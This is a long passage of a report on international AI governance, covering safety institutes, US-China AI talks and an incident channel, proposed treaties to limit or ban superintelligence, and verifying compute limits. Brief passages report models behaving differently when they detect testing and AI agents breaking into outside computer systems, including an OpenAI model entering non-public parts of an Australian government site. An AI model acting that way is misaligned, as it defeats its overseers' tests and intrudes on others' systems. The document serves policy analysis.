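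### Government testing

In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to let the British institute test their models had not yet given it pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

Access to models improved in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute. The British and American institutes later tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published their findings. Among other things, they examined whether the models could help with biological research or cyber attacks.

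The companies still decided what to share and when. Google told reporters that it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the British institute only after releasing it to the public. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), a November article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes American regulation as still light and says the government merely encourages companies to submit their models.

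The testing has given governments some of the experienced staff a future inspectorate would need. But companies can decline the tests, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to do so, which makes voluntary testing a poor substitute for inspection.

### The institutes' new names

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Much of its research continued, including work on the risk of people losing control of AI.

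The American change went further. Vice-President Harris had presented the US AI Safety Institute as part of an international effort on safety. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. CAISI kept the job of arranging voluntary tests with companies, but Lutnick also asked it to assess the AI of foreign rivals and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

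China was not part of the testing agreement made at Bletchley, and CAISI has partly closed that gap by testing rivals' models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could test without China's permission because DeepSeek lets anyone download them. This approach works only for models that a company has chosen to release, and those may not be its most capable.

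The network that leaders had proposed in Seoul held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In a trial, several members tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to see whether their results would match. They found that small differences in method could change a score. If governments ever use tests to enforce a threshold, they will need to agree on these details first, because otherwise a developer's model could pass in one country and fail in another.

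In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "Safety", which the British and American member institutes had already dropped from their own names. China is not a member and presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, around the time of the Paris summit.

### The International AI Safety Report

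The scientific report has come closer to what its organisers described than any other promise made at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version just before the Seoul summit and a full edition in January 2025. Almost 100 experts contributed, including nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Two short updates followed in late 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly publication, much as a British MP had feared in 2023.

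The second edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It warned that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, which makes tests before release less reliable. This is awkward for the governments, because testing was the main practical measure they had agreed on at Bletchley.

The United States supported the first edition of Bengio's report but not the second. Sunak's model for the project was the IPCC, where governments approve the summary of each report line by line. Bengio's report has no such procedure, so it can go ahead without American support, but governments can also ignore it more easily.

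### The United Nations

The UN has created a second scientific body and a forum open to all its members. Both originated in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement from September 2024. The General Assembly adopted their details without a vote in August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their annual summary of research must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and others. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and limited both bodies to non-military AI.

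The consensus had broken down by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two American scientists still became members, as did two from China.

These bodies include the many countries that were not represented at Bletchley, and the UN can keep them going without finding a new host every year. But neither has the power to negotiate limits. In September 2026, speakers at the General Assembly called on governments to rein in rogue AI. Al-Sayed reports that the Trump administration was meanwhile criticising AI developers for "globalist governance" proposals and arguing that the United States had to outpace China.

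### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of their meeting.

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described talks planned for the autumn as the first AI dialogue between the two governments under Trump. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Americans wanted the talks because they feared falling behind, and pointed to AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world.

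A more immediate reason was a series of security failures. From July 2026, successive reports described frontier models breaking into computer systems during tests. Anthropic called for developers to slow down, and the heads of other AI companies expressed support.

On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides did not discuss American export controls on AI chips. This made the talks easier but left out the subject that most affects how much AI each country can build. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, found experts hopeful about cooperation on shared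 weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. On 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, with another exchange due by November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, and within days he ordered federal agencies to use it, so the American name does not mean that the dialogue is specifically about AI that far exceeds human abilities.

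Xi and Trump differed on restraint. Xi said at the White House that both countries should keep AI development "always under human control". Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments would have to report or what should happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who had warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

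An incident in June 2026 shows how this could happen. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If an American model broke into a Chinese government system in the same way, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from an American company's computers. A quick message from Washington might persuade them that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

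The obvious model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1987. Al-Sayed thinks a similar arrangement for AI could calm a crisis, and that even agreeing on a standard message format would make governments think through the practical problems. But the nuclear centres send notices about weapons that governments own, while frontier AI belongs to companies. The American government cannot warn China about an incident it has not heard of, and some of the recent break-ins became public only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed therefore considers a channel pointless unless governments also regulate the companies and hold them accountable.

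### The White House accord with AI companies

Trump chose a voluntary arrangement with the companies instead. On 29 September 2026, three days after the announcement with China, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

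- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the others' reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

The accord goes further than the Seoul commitments by asking for four layers of checks, including one from outside the company. But it is weaker in that no layer sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. It also creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

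The signatories accepted that governments might one day turn these measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as settling the matter. The channel with China still lacks a requirement to tell the government promptly when something goes wrong.

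### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, before the presidents met again, Bessent described a fairly ambitious agenda for the dialogue. He said it would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither subject. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

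Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to work together on AI's security risks. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also reached an understanding on military AI. The table separates what the governments put in writing in September and November from what their leaders and officials only said.

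| Subject | In writing | Only said |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments announced that they would establish one | Bessent: each side should swiftly report serious incidents involving its models |
| Dialogue | Both announced talks on AI's risks and benefits | Bessent: the talks should cover checks before release and human authority over important decisions |
| General limits | China's account of the Shenzhen meeting called for AI to remain under human control | Trump: the two countries need some guardrails, with no details |
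| Military AI | Nothing | Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions |

Bessent described the military understanding in more than one way. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and, in the same interview, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would require human involvement even when a drone chooses a single target, while the second would let the drone choose by itself if a person had approved the wider operation. He also did not explain whether "involved" means that a person must approve a decision or only watch.

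Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Without a text, officials in the two countries may understand the promise differently. American and Soviet officials had this problem in 1962, after an unrecorded conversation about nuclear test inspections. The understanding that Biden and Xi reached in 2024 was narrower, covering only nuclear weapons, but the White House wrote it down.

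Bessent's account is still some evidence of what the American government is prepared to accept. He listed the understanding among the trip's main achievements. The Chinese government has its own reasons to support human control, which Xi has repeatedly called for. Bessent also said that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding, but in the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two governments may therefore find it easier to agree on how armies use AI, or on warning each other about accidents, than on anything that would slow development.

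Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami.

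## Proposed AI treaties built on the earlier ones

Since 2023, AI companies, researchers and campaigners have proposed much stricter rules than the declarations and voluntary promises produced at the summits. Their proposals include an international inspectorate, a worldwide cap on training compute, an alliance that offers access to AI in exchange for restraint, and a ban on superintelligence that members could enforce with air strikes. Most of these plans borrow openly from nuclear and chemical arms control. No government has opened negotiations on any of them.

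### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023, six months before the Bletchley summit, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. This authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict their deployment. Companies could follow such rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make them law. Developers of weaker models would not need licences or audits.

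The plan would allow superintelligence to be built under supervision. The three also suggested that governments might merge the leading projects or limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. But they thought stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway. They also expected enormous benefits from the technology, which their own company was trying to build. They did not explain why a government would let foreign inspectors in. The IAEA can offer help with peaceful nuclear energy in return for access, but OpenAI's post includes no equivalent incentive.

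Akash Wasil, who led the study of five security agreements, later pointed out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024) that the IAEA and the OPCW can inspect and report but depend on powerful governments for serious punishment. Besides Iran and Syria, he cites the case of Russia, itself a great power. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia faced American sanctions, but by that November the OPCW had opened no official investigation. An AI agency would have this problem from the start, because the two countries it most needed to inspect, the United States and China, can both veto action by the Security Council.

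Wasil still sees value in an agency that can establish facts other governments will trust. He also does not expect an agreement to last forever. It would hold off a race while a joint international laboratory learned to control advanced AI, and the laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years to do so. This is a good answer to the objection that treaties eventually break down, as long as the laboratory learns to do this before the agreement ends.

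### A compute cap and a single laboratory

*Taking control*, which Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI wrote for the Bletchley summit, describes a laboratory of this kind called the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks. Scientists from all the member countries would work at MAGIC under strict security, and nobody else could build the most powerful systems. Miotti compares MAGIC to CERN, but its monopoly makes it more like the Atomic Development Authority that American consultants proposed in 1946, which would have done all the world's research on atomic explosives.

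Outside MAGIC, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4, which was already on sale, had probably used more than ten times as many. For models below the cap but above a lower "danger threshold", developers would have to show regulators that a model was safe before they built it. Miotti took this idea from industries such as nuclear power, where American regulators aim to keep a plant from adding more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of cancer. He objected that AI companies' own safety policies let development continue until testers found a danger. Under his proposal, a developer might have to show that its model could not deceive people without being told to. Miotti conceded that experts do not know how to show this, so at first the review could block most of the projects it covered.

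MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", a procedure for quickly halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Governments would practise it regularly, for example by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

Countries that joined would share MAGIC's expertise, while those that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and might face sanctions. Miotti hoped that governments would see a draft treaty six months after Bletchley and that most of the major AI powers would have signed within a year. The Seoul summit took place about six months after Bletchley, but there was no treaty to discuss.

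The plan would give one organisation sole control of what might be the world's most powerful technology. Miotti replies that a few private companies were already racing to build it without democratic oversight, whereas MAGIC would answer to its members. That would be an improvement only if the members could control it, and *Taking control* does not set out how they would vote or remove its leaders. A single secure laboratory would also be easier for one government to seize than the scattered plants of the 1946 plan.

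### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes an alliance instead of a world laboratory. The United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe account for more than 90% of the value of the supply chain for advanced chips, and O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, wants them to use this as leverage. Members would make three commitments:

- **Safety.** Each government would hold its own frontier AI developers to common standards.
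- **Shared benefits.** The countries that gained most from AI would help the others, especially poorer ones.
- **Non-proliferation.** Members would keep dangerous capabilities from outsiders, mainly by controlling exports of chips, cloud computing and model weights.

The exchange of benefits for restraint comes from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" and the NPT. The export controls resemble those of COCOM, the committee Western countries used to coordinate their restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc.

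Under O'Keefe's proposal, governments would test models for dangerous capabilities and restrict only those that had them, with no fixed cap on training. He thinks states would not trust an international body to regulate their AI industries directly, so each would enforce the standards itself. Experts from a central organisation would inspect each state's enforcement, and members would also review one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of frontier chips and software.

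The threat of expulsion would deter a country that had to import its chips but would hardly deter the United States, which has the leading chip designer and most of the leading AI companies. O'Keefe admits that governments may be lenient with their national champions and would find it even harder to regulate their own AI projects.

The benefits would include cheap access to frontier models, help with adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity and cash. Many developing countries think the IAEA has given less help than it promised, so O'Keefe wants the recipients to help write the terms. But generous help could also weaken the agreement, because a country might accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and misuse them, as India misused its Canadian reactor. O'Keefe considers this problem crucial and does not claim to have solved it.

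Countries outside the alliance could also see the plan as a way to make America's lead permanent, which is how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. O'Keefe answers that most states willing to accept the rules should be able to join. He leaves open whether China could join, but says its absence would seriously weaken the plan if it learned to make advanced chips itself. He also expects China to offer poorer countries help with fewer conditions.

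### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Their fifteen-article draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and forbids all members from building it.

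Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The draft therefore limits the size of training runs:

- **Up to 10²² operations.** Anyone may train a model without reporting it.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴.** The developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Above 10²⁴.** Training is forbidden, although the agreement's technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
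- **Further training of existing models.** The limit is 10²³ operations.

People could keep using existing models, but the ban would cover even new ones well behind the frontier. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about three times the maximum computation permitted.

The agreement would also require owners to place under monitoring any group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform up to 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10²² operations would take about a week, and one of 10²⁴ would take two years. To finish the larger run much sooner, a cheat would have to hide a much larger group of chips or secretly link several small ones.

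Limits on compute would not be enough, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher's team uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, developers would need only 1/81 as much, and the cap would have to drop from 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²² operations to keep out the same models. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Members would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher's team estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough that governments could keep track of many of them.

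The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could add members later. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and propose new limits. Its director could tighten the rules at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

| Provision | Main precedent | How the draft differs |
|---|---|---|
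| General ban | The NPT's opening article | It binds the leading powers too, and members must help or at least not obstruct reasonable efforts to stop outsiders |
| Numerical limit on training | A 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons | Officials can change the limit quickly |
| Lists of chips and their locations | START I | Private companies own most of the equipment |
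| Secrecy and bans in research | The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | The restrictions apply in every member country |
| Challenge inspections | The Chemical Weapons Convention | The Executive Council must agree unanimously |
| Withdrawal | The Chemical Weapons Convention, with 90 days' notice | A country must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips |

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also cited the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He said states had done similar things "to some extent", but told the audience not to conclude from this that the plan was normal.

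The MIRI draft's rule on challenge inspections is a serious weakness. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused country cannot block an inspection alone. Under the draft, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had cheated. The draft partly makes up for this by having the two countries monitor each other with their own intelligence services, and by letting any member act on credible evidence without waiting for the council.

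### Enforcement by force

The first penalties would be sanctions, visa bans and the loss of AI hardware. If these failed, or if there was no time to try them, a member could take "Protective Actions" under the draft. It could sabotage another country's AI project with a cyber attack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if that country had never joined the treaty. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, but it would decide by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a ruling against itself.

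This clause could start a war of the kind that arms control is supposed to prevent. If American intelligence mistook a permitted data centre in China for a secret superintelligence project and bombed it, China, which has nuclear weapons, might retaliate despite having promised not to. Scher and his colleagues reply that states would use force against a threat to their survival whether or not a treaty mentioned it. They think clear rules would deter cheats and make misuse less likely, and they describe military action as a last resort.

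The precedents that Scher's team cites are discouraging. One is the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, which came two years after Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes. Another is the June 2025 attacks on Iran, which cut off inspectors' access. The team says that a precedent shows only that states can take an action, which may still fail to achieve its aim.

### What a halt would cost, and why states might accept it

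Scher and his colleagues presented the version titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. It openly acknowledges the agreement's drawbacks. The world would give up benefits from better general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades. Companies and investors would lose money, inspectors might learn secrets, and the United States would give up its technological lead.

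Scher's team mainly replies that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more than governments accept from any other technology. Readers who put the risk much lower may not find the bargain attractive. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the paper cites, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more, but most put it lower. The team also estimates that a Chinese company would catch up with the American lead within about six months if the United States paused alone, so they insist on a pause that covers both countries.

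The agreement would also concentrate power. Governments would monitor chips and researchers, and the United States and China could amend the treaty without other members' consent. Scher and his colleagues accept that a government could abuse the monitoring, but they consider the present course more dangerous because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence (one that did what its makers wanted). That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but it gives smaller countries little reason to accept a council on which they have no vote. To persuade them to join, the draft relies mainly on security, access to permitted AI and the threat of sanctions if they refuse.

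In mid-2025, Scher's team thought neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) therefore suggests reaching the agreement in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips within their own borders. Next, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. Finally, they would negotiate limits they could verify. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but neither government has promised to give notice of training runs.

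### The campaigns for a ban

Most campaigners have asked for something simpler. In October 2025 an open statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

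The statement does not mention a treaty, a limit on compute or an inspection body, and it does not say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. These omissions probably made it easier for people with such different politics to sign. But the UN's talks on cloning failed once governments had to agree on exactly what to ban, and supporters of this statement could disagree in the same way.

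Several British politicians have since argued that their country should lead. During the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the former Labour minister Lord Hunt recalled in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain had helped negotiate the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the treaty against landmines. He conceded that this was a difficult time for global agreements and that military powers had an incentive to seek an advantage from superintelligence. But he argued that states had reached agreements during the Cold War, and that a country racing ahead might lose control of its own military systems. He did not propose a way to check compliance.

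Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, made a similar case in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He wrote that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. He also recalled that before the first atomic test, scientists calculated that the explosion was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, whereas AI scientists can offer no such reassurance about superintelligence.

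Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then gather a coalition of states for a global ban. A British ban would not stop American or Chinese companies. Browne agrees that Britain cannot solve the problem alone, but believes that every government shares an interest in avoiding a technology nobody can control. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons helped to produce a treaty, but he led a superpower, and the Soviet Union violated it anyway.

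Miotti (2026) says more about enforcement in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in June by the online magazine Persuasion. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence and then negotiate an international ban based on "trust but verify", a phrase associated with Ronald Reagan's arms control talks. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it. Miotti thinks enforcement is possible because only a few companies make advanced chips and satellites can see large data centres, although better algorithms and chips could soon make superintelligence too easy to hide. His 2023 plan included an international laboratory that might eventually build advanced AI safely, but the essay does not.

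Miotti admits that there is little interest in Washington in international cooperation, but replies that people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and that no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that even North Korea has not used its bombs. But these campaigners fear that building superintelligence even once would be fatal, so it matters more that North Korea built nuclear weapons despite a treaty and sanctions. The website also argues that no government would race to build superintelligence if it believed that everyone, including its own leaders, would die. If so, campaigners first need to convince the governments best able to build it that the danger is real.

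The proposals made some progress in September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests that summer. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, described an American bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. On the same day, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning.

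At the UN that week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, but Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Security Council they wanted international cooperation, common standards for testing and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, responded for the institute in *Statement*. He asked every country to license AI developers, halt work on AI that improves itself and shut unsafe companies out of its market. A government can close its market without a treaty or American consent, and the threat of closure would be serious if large economies made it together. It would have much less effect on a company that kept its most dangerous model for its own use.

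## Checking compliance: a limit on large training runs

Most proposed AI treaties would work only if outsiders could tell how much compute a developer has used to train a model. Compute is easier to monitor than the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy code or data onto a drive, but a large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for months and uses as much electricity as a town. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that governments can keep chips from a country through export controls, and that the number of operations used in training is a measurable but rough indicator of what a model can do.

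### What the two governments would declare

Daley tests the idea on an imaginary agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above an agreed number of operations and let it be monitored. Secret runs above that number would violate the agreement, but declared runs could be any size. The governments would get warning of each other's progress, which is less than a cap would give them, but they would also have to give up less.

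The two governments would first draw up inventories of their AI chips, and each would look for data centres that the other had left out. Laboratories, cloud companies and other owners of large clusters would keep records of what their chips did, in a form that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A secretariat run jointly by the two countries would compare reports from these records with the inventories and other evidence. If the secretariat found a discrepancy, it would ask for managed access, an inspection under rules that protect unrelated secrets.

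Declaring the number of operations in a training run requires agreed rules for counting them. Epoch AI, a research group, counts a multiplication combined with an addition as two operations in its estimates, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. A company that counted the pair as one could report a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations as 0.9 × 10²⁶ and stay under a threshold of 10²⁶. Panda (2026) calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)" in *Trust, but P(verify)*, which draws lessons for AI from nuclear verification.

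### How many chips a large run needs

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and developers train on Nvidia's H100, which researchers often use as a unit. An H100 performs up to 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 40% of that. A run at the threshold then takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 29,000 chips.

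The largest runs are now well beyond this. According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate in Epoch's database in December 2026 was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. At the same speed, training Astra in 100 days would have taken about 272,000 H100s, or about 120,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which are a little over twice as fast. The database has no estimate for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, so governments would learn something from declarations that the public doesn't know.

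Ho and colleagues estimated a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, developers would need a third as many chips to reach the same ability after one year and 1/27 as many after three.

| H100s needed for 100 days | Now | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| To match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today | 29,000 | 9,600 | 1,070 |
| To match GPT-6 Astra | 272,000 | 91,000 | 10,100 |

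The threefold rate may not last, but even at a twofold rate, the smaller model would need only about 3,600 chips after three years. A violator could also train for longer on fewer chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 290 days on 10,000 H100s.

How much this matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If it is meant to warn each government about the other's most advanced project, the threshold can stay near the frontier, where the compute used to train language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If it is meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, the threshold has to fall every year, and inspectors have to look for ever smaller groups of chips.

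*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares plans that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. By the same calculation, a developer breaking the ban would need about 290 H100s running for 100 days to reach the lowest limit, and about 290,000 to reach the highest in the same time.

### Counting the chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, which makes the chips easier to count. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging into a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think that this would work today and that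 governments could halt chip production if it failed. But most of these companies are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so the United States and China could not do this without other governments.

Chips already in use are harder to count. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research would leave around a million untraced. That is still about 35 times as many as the run in the example needs, although those chips may have many different owners.

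Smuggled chips would cause an immediate problem. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That would buy some 96,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, enough for three runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. China would have to either declare these chips, and so admit how its companies had evaded American export controls, or leave them out and cheat from the first day.

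The inventories would also have to cover far more than the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Inventories would also go out of date quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a complete list would cover only about 30% of capacity after a year without updates.

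The burden would fall more heavily on the United States than on China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the American share of the compute installed since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, so the United States would have roughly seven times as much to declare and open to monitoring.

### Finding undeclared data centres

Satellites can find large data centres without the other country's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can fairly reliably detect sites with at least about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, which draw around 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building, while a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. In a 2025 test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site in the sample above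 10 megawatts and missed all four below.

Electricity records have the same problem. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Factories and cryptocurrency miners also use a lot of power around the clock.

The 29,000 chips in the example are well above the satellite limit today. After one year of threefold improvement, a developer could train an equally capable model with just under the limit, and after three years, matching Astra would take only slightly more chips than the limit. The limit comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but it assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a determined state might conceal even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult.

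People may notice violations that satellites miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, which governments could start with little preparation. Nobody knows how well these would work, since that depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are. But defectors helped expose the secret Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes.

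### Checking what the chips did

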